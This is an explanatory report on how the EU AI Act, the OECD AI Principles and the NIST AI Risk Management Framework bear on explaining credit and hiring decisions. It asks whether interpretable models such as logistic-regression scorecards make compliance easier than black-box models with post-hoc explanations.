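# Explaining high-stakes automated decisions under the EU AI Act, the OECD AI Principles and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and whether interpretable models make it easier

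## Automated decisions, the two ways to explain them, and the three instruments

Explaining an automated decision means saying how a computer system reached a result that affects someone's life, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. Banks, employers, schools and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets credit, a job, a school place or a benefit. Some leave the whole decision to the system, while others show its output to a member of staff, who then decides. Lawmakers and standard-setters want these systems to be explainable and overseen by people. They have said so in documents including the European Union's AI Act, the AI Principles of the OECD (an organisation of 38 countries that works mainly on economic policy) and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US government's institute for measurement and standards.

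Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026). A deployer uses the system professionally. A bank that builds its own credit model and lends with it is both. The affected person is the person the decision is about. A high-risk AI system faces strict requirements under the Act because of what it is used for. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses credit scoring as its example.

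### From a person's data to a decision

In a fictional example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Her debts equal 45% of her income, she has missed two payments in the past 24 months, and she has been in her job for one year.

The bank has records of earlier borrowers: the same sort of facts about each, plus whether each one repaid. A training procedure runs through those records and looks for a formula that predicts default (failure to repay) from the facts. The formula that comes out is the model. Put the applicant's facts into it and the result is a score, often an estimated probability that she will default. In logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the calculation has two steps:

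$$z = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{debt ratio} + b_2 \times \text{missed payments} + b_3 \times \text{years in job}$$

$$\text{probability of default} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights, $b_0$ to $b_3$. The weight on missed payments would probably be positive, since they raise the risk, and the weight on years in the job negative. The second line only converts the sum, $z$, to a probability between 0 and 1. A $z$ of −2 becomes about 0.12, and a $z$ of 0 becomes 0.5.

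To turn the applicant's probability of 0.12 into a decision, the bank has to choose a cut-off. That choice depends on how much risk the bank wants to carry, and facts about the applicant can't settle it. The bank would refuse her if it rejected everyone above 0.10, but would give her the loan if it moved the cut-off to 0.15. An explanation of the model alone therefore leaves out part of the reason for her refusal.

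In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between a system's output and its process. For a loan application, the output is "approved or denied". The process is the design, workflow and documentation behind the system, and the data used to develop it. People can ask for an explanation of either.

Hiring systems work in much the same way, with a score for each candidate, but the accuracy of the score is harder to check. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, though not whether the people it refused would have. An employer has no comparable measure, and Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that it is unclear even from whose perspective a hiring decision should count as accurate.

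### An interpretable model, or a black box with an explanation added

One way to explain the applicant's score is to use a model simple enough to read. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, because the model is itself the explanation. Regression models and decision trees are the usual examples. A toy decision tree for loans might first test whether the applicant missed more than one payment in 24 months and, if so, whether her debts exceed 40% of her income. If both are true, she is refused the loan. Anyone can trace her path through the tree and show her which answer would have led to a different branch.

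Schnurr, drawing on a survey of the research, lists three degrees to which a person can understand a model. The loosest is algorithmic transparency, where a user can understand how the model gets from input to output, and that process can be fully explored with mathematical analysis. Decomposability is stricter and requires every input, parameter and calculation to make sense to a person without extra tools. Simulatability is the strictest and requires that a person can hold the whole model in mind and work out its answer. In this comparison, an interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read and follow. A logistic regression with three inputs qualifies, but one with four hundred arguably doesn't, even though each weight is clear on its own.

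The alternative is a black-box model, whose calculation is too complex for a person to follow even with full access to it. Companies may also keep such a model secret. Schnurr gives the example of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Billions of numerical values specify it completely, but reading them would tell a person almost nothing about why it produced a given answer. Credit models are far smaller, but one that adds up the results of several hundred decision trees is still too complex for a person to work through by hand.

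People who use a black-box model have to explain its decisions afterwards with a separate method, which is called post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods don't require access to the model's internals. For example, analysts can feed the model slightly altered versions of the applicant's data (a little less debt, one fewer missed payment), record how the score changes, and fit a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate approximates the black box for applicants similar to her.

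The resulting explanation can take several forms. An attribution gives each input a share of the output. It might attribute most of the applicant's score to her missed payments, less to her debts, and a little to her short time in the job. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Phillips and colleagues borrow an everyday example: if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train. For the applicant, it might give a lower level of debt at which the bank would have lent to her.

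*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* describes how counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that flips the decision. The result depends heavily on how one measures distance and which facts one assumes can change independently. The data don't determine whether ten percentage points less debt is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment, so someone has to decide. The applicant can pay down debt, but she can only wait for a missed payment to drop out of the 24-month window.

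An interpretable model can also yield attributions and counterfactuals, and a person can check them against the model's formula. With a black box, the explanation is separate from the calculation, and the two may not match. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and stress that it is independent of whether the decision was right. The bank may be right that the applicant would default and still give her a false reason for the refusal. Stability is whether similar cases, or repeated runs of the same method, give similar explanations.

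Schnurr finds no consensus in the literature on the terminology, which causes some confusion. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the result means for the user. Interpretability in this sense describes what a person understands about an output. It is different from having an interpretable model, because a bank could supply it for a black-box model.

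### One decision or the whole system

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as the applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across everyone. Phillips and colleagues use logistic regression to show the difference. The model's weights are a global explanation because they are the same for every borrower. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's figure for that fact shows how much the fact added to her sum, which is a local explanation.

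Local and global explanations can differ and both be correct. A bank might find that missed payments best separate good borrowers from bad across all its customers, yet reject a man with no missed payments solely because of his debts. A letter telling him that payment history is the most important factor would describe the system accurately but wouldn't explain why he was rejected.

The reverse problem matters more for supervision. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one refusal cannot show whether the bank turns down women more often than men with the same finances. Finding that out requires looking at the whole model or at many decisions together. With an interpretable model, the same formula explains both the applicant's case and the general pattern. For black-box models, Schnurr notes, analysts often build the global explanation by aggregating many local ones, so errors in the local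 explanations can carry over.

### Three audiences

The applicant, the loan officer who reviews her case and the authority that supervises the bank all want an explanation, but one text is unlikely to suit all three. Phillips and colleagues make it a principle that an explanation is meaningful only if its intended recipient understands it. They also see a tension with accuracy, because a detailed explanation may reflect the system's processing well but be too hard for most readers to follow, while a short one that everybody understands leaves things out. They give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains the same finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate.

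The affected person usually has no technical training and cares about one decision. She wants to know why the bank refused her, whether it relied on a mistake (one of those missed payments may have been the bank's own error), and what she could change before applying again. She needs a local explanation in plain words, detailed enough for her to object to the decision.

The loan officer, by contrast, needs to know when the score is unreliable. Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, monitor, disregard, override or stop an AI system, and she can't sensibly override a score without that knowledge. Suppose the bank trained its model on salaried employees and the next applicant is a self-employed carpenter. Phillips and colleagues would want the system to flag this case as outside its knowledge limits, the conditions for which its designers built it. Schnurr suggests that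 telling an overseer how uncertain the model is about an output will sometimes help more than explaining the output. Explanations can also mislead overseers. For example, Schnurr cites research in which users were more likely to follow an explanation that confirmed what they already believed. This is related to the better-known problem of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

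Regulators mostly ask whether the system meets the rules for all applicants and whether the bank can prove it. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. Its components include testing, data governance, documentation and internal audit. An examiner can work through a long technical file that would be no use to the applicant.

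Secrecy further widens the gap between what different audiences are told. Phillips and colleagues warn that a company's explanations, though harmless individually, could expose its intellectual property when enough of them are combined. A bank thus has a motive to tell applicants less than it tells its supervisor. Counterfactuals appeal to companies partly because they need not reveal how the model works inside.

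### A regulation, a recommendation and a voluntary framework

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state without a national statute. Authorities can impose fines for significant breaches. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha contrasts this binding approach with that of regulators elsewhere, who have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council have already amended it through their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of 8 July 2026.

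The OECD's principles are part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which member countries revised in 2023 and 2024. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment between governments and is not legally binding, although other members expect a country that adheres to it to do its best to put it into practice. The principles also address the organisations that develop and use AI, but the applicant could not take her bank to court for ignoring them.

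NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary resource for organisations of any size and in any sector. In a 2020 law, the US Congress directed NIST to produce it. NIST is now revising the text. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The list did not include explainability.

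Texts without legal force can still shape how people read the law. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's, and Schnurr uses NIST's distinction between explainability and interpretability to work out what the AI Act requires.

### The question, and why people dispute it

Researchers disagree about how far interpretable models make it easier to meet these demands. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, as reported by Phillips and colleagues, argues that organisations should avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a comparison in criminal justice where interpretable models predicted reoffending just as well. Schnurr, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, thinks that simplifying a model must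 make it somewhat less accurate, though he grants that specialised interpretable models can do relatively well on tabular data, the kind found in a loan file. Researchers also disagree about post-hoc explanations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that current local methods convey nothing tangible unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable, and *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) treats their instability as inherent and not fixable by better methods. Schnurr sees potential in them if they are carefully vetted for each use. He also cites an experiment in which people were worse at predicting the output of some interpretable models than that of black boxes, so being able to read a model does not guarantee understanding it. The AI Act's requirements are also disputed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026)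 says the Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk systems, whereas Schnurr thinks good general documentation of the system will often be enough. If he is right, a well-documented black box may satisfy much of the law, and a readable model would have an advantage only where somebody must account for an individual decision.

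## Checking whether the EU AI Act covers a decision, and from when

The Act's high-risk rules bind a bank only if its tool meets the legal definition of an AI system, the use counts as high-risk, and the rules have started to apply. It makes sense to check in that order because a simple enough model may not meet the definition. The bank would then have no high-risk duties, which would be the biggest advantage an interpretable model could offer.

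### Is the tool an AI system?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025) split this into seven elements. Most are easy to meet, and nearly all disputes are about whether a system "infers". A program has enough autonomy if it produces the score by itself, even when someone has to type in the applicant's details. Because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt, a model whose weights never change after training also qualifies.

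Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, counts machine learning as AI, along with logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software reasons from knowledge that people have encoded. It excludes simple traditional software and systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission takes the words "infers how to" to refer to the building of a system, so where the rules came from matters a great deal.

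On the face of it, whether the Act covers the toy decision tree for loans, with its tests for missed payments and debts, depends on how the tree was made. If the bank's credit committee wrote it, it is a hand-written rule set and falls outside the Act. If a training procedure found the same tree in the records of earlier borrowers, it is a product of supervised learning, which the guidelines count as an AI technique, so the Act appears to cover it. This difference in coverage exists even though both versions would refuse the same people for the same reasons and a loan officer could read either one.

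Software that follows hand-written rules can still count as AI, though. Expert systems also rest on knowledge that people wrote down, and the guidelines give early systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, although a later paragraph blurs the distinction by mentioning "non-AI medical device expert systems". Software seems to count as AI if it combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody spelled out, rather than merely executing them. A benefits office that encodes several hundred eligibility provisions and lets an inference engine work out how they interact is much closer to using AI than the credit committee is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that a system can be high-risk AI without any training. It sets data rules for high-risk systems that don't involve trained models, and it includes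 expert systems in a list of AI types for approving outside assessors.

The logistic-regression scorecard is the hard case. A scorecard is a table of points for facts about a loan applicant, which are added up to give a score. A lender can get the points by rescaling the weights of a logistic regression. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines seems to exclude scorecards. It places outside the definition any system used to improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", because such systems don't go beyond basic data processing. Long and established use could be a sign that a system fits this description, and lenders have used credit scorecards for decades. Some readers took the passage as a plain exclusion. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission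 had left out systems based on logistic regression, and *What is an AI system*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts linear regression outside the Act too.

The case for including the scorecard starts from the Act, which has no exception for old or simple methods. Recital 12 says that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Fitting weights to past borrowers' records is learning in any ordinary sense. It also matches the guidelines' description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough.

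ICCL also reads paragraph 42 narrowly, which seems right. The paragraph's heading concerns systems for improving mathematical optimisation, and its examples are a physics simulation that machine learning speeds up and a satellite network that allocates bandwidth. A scorecard that sorts loan applicants doesn't speed anything up. ICCL also argues, less convincingly, that using logistic regression to decide about people involves "adjustments of their decision making models", which the guidelines don't exclude. A scorecard whose points the bank has fixed doesn't adjust anything while in use, so this argument works only if the original training counts as an adjustment.

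Paragraph 49 may provide another exemption. It excludes every system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Its examples are trivial, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and a scorecard that calculates each applicant's probability of default does much more. Logistic regression could still be called a basic rule, but the paragraph's test is performance, not method. A bank's black-box model would therefore also fall outside the Act if a logistic regression predicted default equally well, which the Commission can hardly have intended.

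Boosted trees are much easier to classify as AI. The method trains many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their results. This is a fairly elaborate form of supervised learning, and the guidelines give fraud detection trained on labelled transactions, which is closely related to credit scoring, as an example of AI. Boosting dates from the 1990s and has also been in established use for many years, but that is more a reason to distrust the age test, which ICCL calls "bizarre", than to exclude boosted trees from the definition.

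The guidelines aren't binding, and they warn against applying the definition mechanically. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A bank that treats its logistic-regression scorecard as exempt is therefore relying on two loosely worded paragraphs against the more natural reading of the Act, and it would be safer to assume that the scorecard is an AI system. Only a plain hand-written rule set is reasonably sure to fall outside the definition, but a bank that uses one gives up whatever it could have learned from its records.

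### Is the use high-risk?

Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. A system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, mainly as a safety component, and has little to do with loans or jobs. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include evaluating a person's creditworthiness, filtering job applications, deciding on admission to schools and universities, and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. The credit entry concerns natural persons, so it doesn't cover a system that scores only limited companies. The entry also expressly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

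Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, covers providers that present a system as suitable for almost anything. If they don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales brochure promotes the system for hiring. This matters most for general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

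Under Article 25, a deployer can also become the provider of a system, with a provider's obligations, by changing the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a bank might buy a tool meant for predicting which customers will open a marketing email, then use its output to assess loan applications. The bank would then be the provider, even though it wrote none of the software.

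Leaving the final decision to a member of staff doesn't take an employer's or bank's system off the list. Annex III covers systems intended to *evaluate* candidates or creditworthiness, which a system does whether or not somebody reviews the result. The Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so it would be strange if having it removed a system from the category. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft gives detailed guidance on the role of human oversight.

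There is a real exemption in Article 6(3), for systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned payslips into figures
- improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a decision letter
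- detects where decisions depart from earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- carries out a task that is only preparatory, such as translating an applicant's documents.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk and cannot use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as economic situation, reliability or performance at work. Credit scoring and ranking job candidates by predicted performance are clear examples. So the systems that affected persons most want explained will rarely qualify for the exemption, while tools that play a minor part in a decision often could. For example, a payslip reader that only extracts income figures has a good claim to the exemption, but it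 probably loses that claim if the provider adds a feature that rates how reliable each applicant's income looks.

None of these tests depends on how readable the model is. A three-question decision tree learned from data and used to score borrowers is as high-risk as several hundred boosted trees doing the same job. Simplicity can help a bank only at the earlier stage of deciding whether the tool is an AI system.

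A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see it. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, telling member states in January that the other safeguards were strong enough (European Commission, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2026). Parliament and the Council kept it and only shortened the form. Authorities can overrule a provider's claim to the exemption, and can fine a provider that used it to get around the rules (European Commission, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025).

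How broadly authorities will apply the exemption is still uncertain. The Commission promised to explain in its classification guidelines what counts as a "preparatory task", a phrase that vendors could interpret very broadly. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, and even the final text won't bind the courts.

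### When do the rules start?

A bank whose credit model is a high-risk AI system still has some time to comply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III uses. The Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus that the rules start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with fixed dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. In the recitals of the amending regulation, they attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

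The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that 2 August 2026 remains the general date for provisions without a date of their own.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions |
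| 2 August 2026 | Provisions without a separate date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as lending and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators (both providers and deployers) of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market. A vendor that sells a credit model to one bank in November 2027 can therefore sell the identical model to a second bank in 2029 without either sale triggering the high-risk duties.

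The cut-off for Annex III systems is therefore 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft classification guidelines give 2 August 2026 instead, because they repeat the old wording of Article 111(2) even though they mention the postponement one paragraph earlier. The guidelines on the definition of an AI system also give the old date, in a footnote.

It is harder to say what counts as a significant change. The European Union's amending regulation refers to changes in design but gives no examples. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements. A system that predates the rules may never have had one. This matters in practice because lenders often refit their models on newer data. Updating the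 weights of a logistic regression without changing its inputs looks like maintenance, while adding applicants' spending histories as an input looks like a new design. Many changes fall between these two, and banks will have to argue about them with little guidance from the text.

The concession has no end date for private banks. A bank could keep an unchanged black-box model for as long as the model remained useful and never have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, but if it introduced an interpretable replacement in 2028, it would have to meet all of them. The transition rules therefore give banks a reason to keep old black-box models, which is unfortunate if interpretable models are easier to explain.

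The exemption is only temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems haven't changed. A benefits office with a system from 2025 has until then, but an office that introduces a new system in 2028 must comply from the start.

### Does the right to an explanation already apply?

The postponement makes it unclear when people can first use Article 86, which lets an affected person ask the deployer to explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The amended Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out in full, gives no separate date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the right concerns decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which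 determines which systems are high-risk, doesn't apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027.

One reading is that the Article 86 right to an explanation already applies. Lawmakers revised the application dates only weeks before August 2026 and could have postponed Article 86 with the rest, but did not. Annex III describes its uses in ordinary language, so it is clear without Article 6 that a bank's credit model is on the list. The reasons for the delay also don't fit Article 86 very well, because a bank can tell an applicant what part a score played in her refusal without waiting for a technical standard.

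On the other reading, Article 86 formally applies but doesn't yet cover any decisions. The Commission said in the December 2025 presentation that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so provisions such as Article 86 "may already apply" but have no practical effect. It was discussing its own proposal, but the same reasoning applies to the final law, which postpones the same sections. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, updated after the amendment, doesn't mention Article 86 among the rules that started in August 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list is only a summary.

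Publications from before the amendment don't settle the matter. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says that the right will apply from 2 August 2026. At the time, though, the classification rules for Annex III were due to start on the same day, so there was no gap between the two dates to consider. A legal opinion on the same site, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, gives August 2026 as the date for most remaining provisions but notes that the planned omnibus might change it.

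The Commission's reading is stronger. If being on the list were enough, the word "high-risk" in Article 86 would add nothing. If the right already applied, it would also be broader now than after December 2027, because deployers couldn't yet invoke the Article 6(3) exemption. A bank might then have to explain the role of its payslip reader this year but not later, which makes little sense.

The grace period supports the same conclusion, although it isn't mentioned in the Commission's presentation. Article 111(2) limits how "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, applies to operators of older systems. Every credit model in use today went into service before 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, then, Article 86 can't yet bind a private bank that uses one of these models, even if the model already counts as high-risk.

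On that argument, the woman whom the bank refused may still be unable to use Article 86 if she applies again in 2028 and the bank has not changed its model. Her right under the Act would depend on when the model first went into service, which she has no obvious way of knowing. In the meantime she has to rely on other law, mainly the EU's data protection rules.

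## What the EU AI Act requires providers to make understandable

The Act puts most of its transparency duties on the provider, who must meet them before the system is used on any applicant. Article 13 covers the information deployers receive, Article 11 covers the documentation authorities can read, and Article 12 covers the logs that providers, deployers and authorities may need later. None of this information goes to the applicant. All three articles apply to new credit and hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

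If a bank buys its credit model from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and has to write the instructions. A bank that builds its own model has to write them for itself. They can be useful even then, because in a large bank the people who train a model and the loan officers who use it may never meet.

### Instructions for the deployer

In the amended text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 13*, providers have a general duty to design high-risk systems that are "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Because the duty concerns design, a good manual does not make a system compliant if a loan officer cannot interpret its output.

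Article 13(1) requires enough transparency for the provider and the deployer to comply with their obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. It gives no other indication of how much is sufficient. The bank's obligations include following the instructions, arranging human oversight, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), written shortly before the Act became law, objected that it set no tangible thresholds for transparency, and the final text doesn't set any either.

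The provider must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Article 13(3) lists what they must contain. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of what the bank's vendor might write.

| Point | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Estimates the risk that a salaried applicant will default on a consumer loan |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | In 78% of test pairs, the borrower who defaulted had a higher score than the one who repaid. Expect worse results in a recession |
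| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Parents who recently returned to work may get scores that overstate their risk |
| (b)(iv), "where applicable" | The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | Shows the three inputs that raised the score most |
| (b)(v), "when appropriate" | Performance for particular people or groups | Less accurate for applicants under 25 |
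| (b)(vi), "when appropriate" | Input data, and relevant facts about training and test data | Count only payments more than 30 days late as missed |
| (b)(vii), "where applicable" | Information for interpreting the output | Of 100 applicants with a score of 0.12, about 12 default |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical help with interpreting outputs | The screen flags self-employed applicants as unlike the training data |

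The remaining points cover contact details, changes the provider has planned, hardware and maintenance, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

Schnurr suggests basing the instructions on model cards, which are short, standardised descriptions of a model's uses, training data and test results. Many platforms that host models already support them. He says a complete card would cover the purpose, accuracy, technical characteristics and data, but usually not much about risks. Cards also tend to leave out the software around the model. If the vendor's software rejects everyone below a certain income before the model runs, a card that covers only the model would omit the reason for those refusals.

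The phrase "where applicable" is harder to interpret. Moreira, Freitas and Novais, in *Towards transparent AI*, ask whether it means where an explanation is technically possible, or where the field of use or another law requires one. The first meaning would reward opacity by excusing vendors whose models cannot be explained, although few vendors could honestly claim that, because post-hoc methods work on so many models. Under the second, a vendor would have to guess whether lending is a field that requires an explanation.

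Point (iv) is better read more narrowly, as requiring a provider to describe any explanation feature its system has. It covers the system's "technical capabilities and characteristics" for providing explanatory information, and on this reading it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to build such a feature. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explainability techniques to both "where applicable" points, but describes them as practices that can help a provider comply.

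### A technical file for the authorities

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (outside assessors) the information they need to judge whether the system complies (European Commission, *Article 11*, amended text). Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms. Credit and hiring systems don't normally need assessment by a notified body, so an authority might not read the provider's documentation until it investigates a problem or decides to inspect.

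The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Point 2(b) covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A vendor selling the three-input logistic regression could cover most of this on one page by printing the formula, saying how it fitted the weights, and explaining why it chose debt ratio, missed payments and years in the job.

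With boosted trees, the vendor can still describe how the method works and which error the training minimised. It is harder to explain the parameters, which in machine learning are the values learned in training, because a boosted model may have thousands and none means much alone. If the drafters used "parameters" to mean inputs, as seems likely, the vendor can rank the inputs by their influence across all borrowers, but it would usually have to trust a post-hoc method for that ranking.

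Point 2(b) also requires the provider to record decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act. A provider that rejected a scorecard because boosted trees predicted default slightly better has arguably traded some transparency under Article 13 for accuracy under Article 15. It would have to record that decision but not prove it was right, which is a much weaker requirement than the proof Rudin would demand before anyone used a black box. But an examiner who reads the file can ask how much accuracy the provider gained, and a provider that never tried a scorecard would be unable to answer.

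Under point 2(e), the provider must assess in the file which technical measures deployers need to interpret the system's outputs. A provider that concluded that loan officers need only the score and a manual would have to defend that conclusion in writing.

Article 11 gives the bank no right to see the technical file. Schnurr treats the instructions for use as a selection from that file and sees advantages in this, since a selection is easier to read and protects the vendor's trade secrets. But the bank may then understand its own credit model less well than its supervisor does. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc et al., 2023) argues that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient for accountable AI, and that the need for secrecy should be re-examined. A bank that wants the full design rationale will have to negotiate for it when it buys the system.

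### Logs that allow people to check the system later

*Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. A credit-model vendor therefore has to decide which events to log, and tell the bank how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

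CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard on logging, defines the purpose of logs fairly narrowly. It describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning well enough for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition by showing that the approved version of the model gave the applicant a score of 0.12 on a certain day, without showing why. The draft also bases how long logs must be kept on the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, they must be kept until people can identify it and trace its source.

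*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs are inadequate when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what, or from poor oversight, and a list of inputs, outputs and errors won't reveal them. This is a fair criticism of a log that shows only the applicant's score when an officer made the final decision. But Article 12 concerns events that the system can record automatically. The vendor's software can log that an officer overrode a score, but it can log her reasons only if she enters them.

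The type of model affects how useful a log is. If the log records the inputs, the model version and the score, anyone with a scorecard's points table can redo the calculation and recover the exact reasons years later. With the same log for a black box, someone could rerun the model but might not recover the explanation. Schnurr notes that LIME, a popular post-hoc method, may give different or even contradictory explanations for the same input. A careful vendor would therefore also log the explanation the officer saw, although Article 12 doesn't expressly require this.

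### Must the deployer be able to understand each output?

The instructions and the technical file describe the system in general, but the loan officer sees one score at a time. The main dispute about these provisions is whether the provider must also enable her to understand why a particular applicant got their score.

Schnurr thinks general information about a system can usually suffice. He distinguishes broad interpretability, which is understanding how a system works, from narrow interpretability, which is understanding why it produced a certain output. Information about the system's characteristics, capabilities, limits and risks provides the first and, in his view, also helps people infer the second. Providers would need an interpretable model or post-hoc explanations only where nothing else could mitigate the risks of a specific use, and he thinks guidelines or standards for each field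 should identify those uses. He takes this position partly because no technical method works everywhere and because interpretability is hard to measure, which makes it difficult to set a threshold.

Schnurr finds support in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023). When it was written, some people expected the Act to force providers to replace black boxes with transparent models, while others thought explanation techniques might be enough to comply. According to Schnurr, the paper concluded that the Act did not mandate explainable-AI methods and relied mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. But the paper analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal. Lawmakers later added points (iv) and (vii) to Article 13(3), as well as the affected person's right to an explanation in Article 86, so the conclusion is weaker evidence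 about the final Act. The additions don't overturn it, because both new points in Article 13 are qualified by "where applicable".

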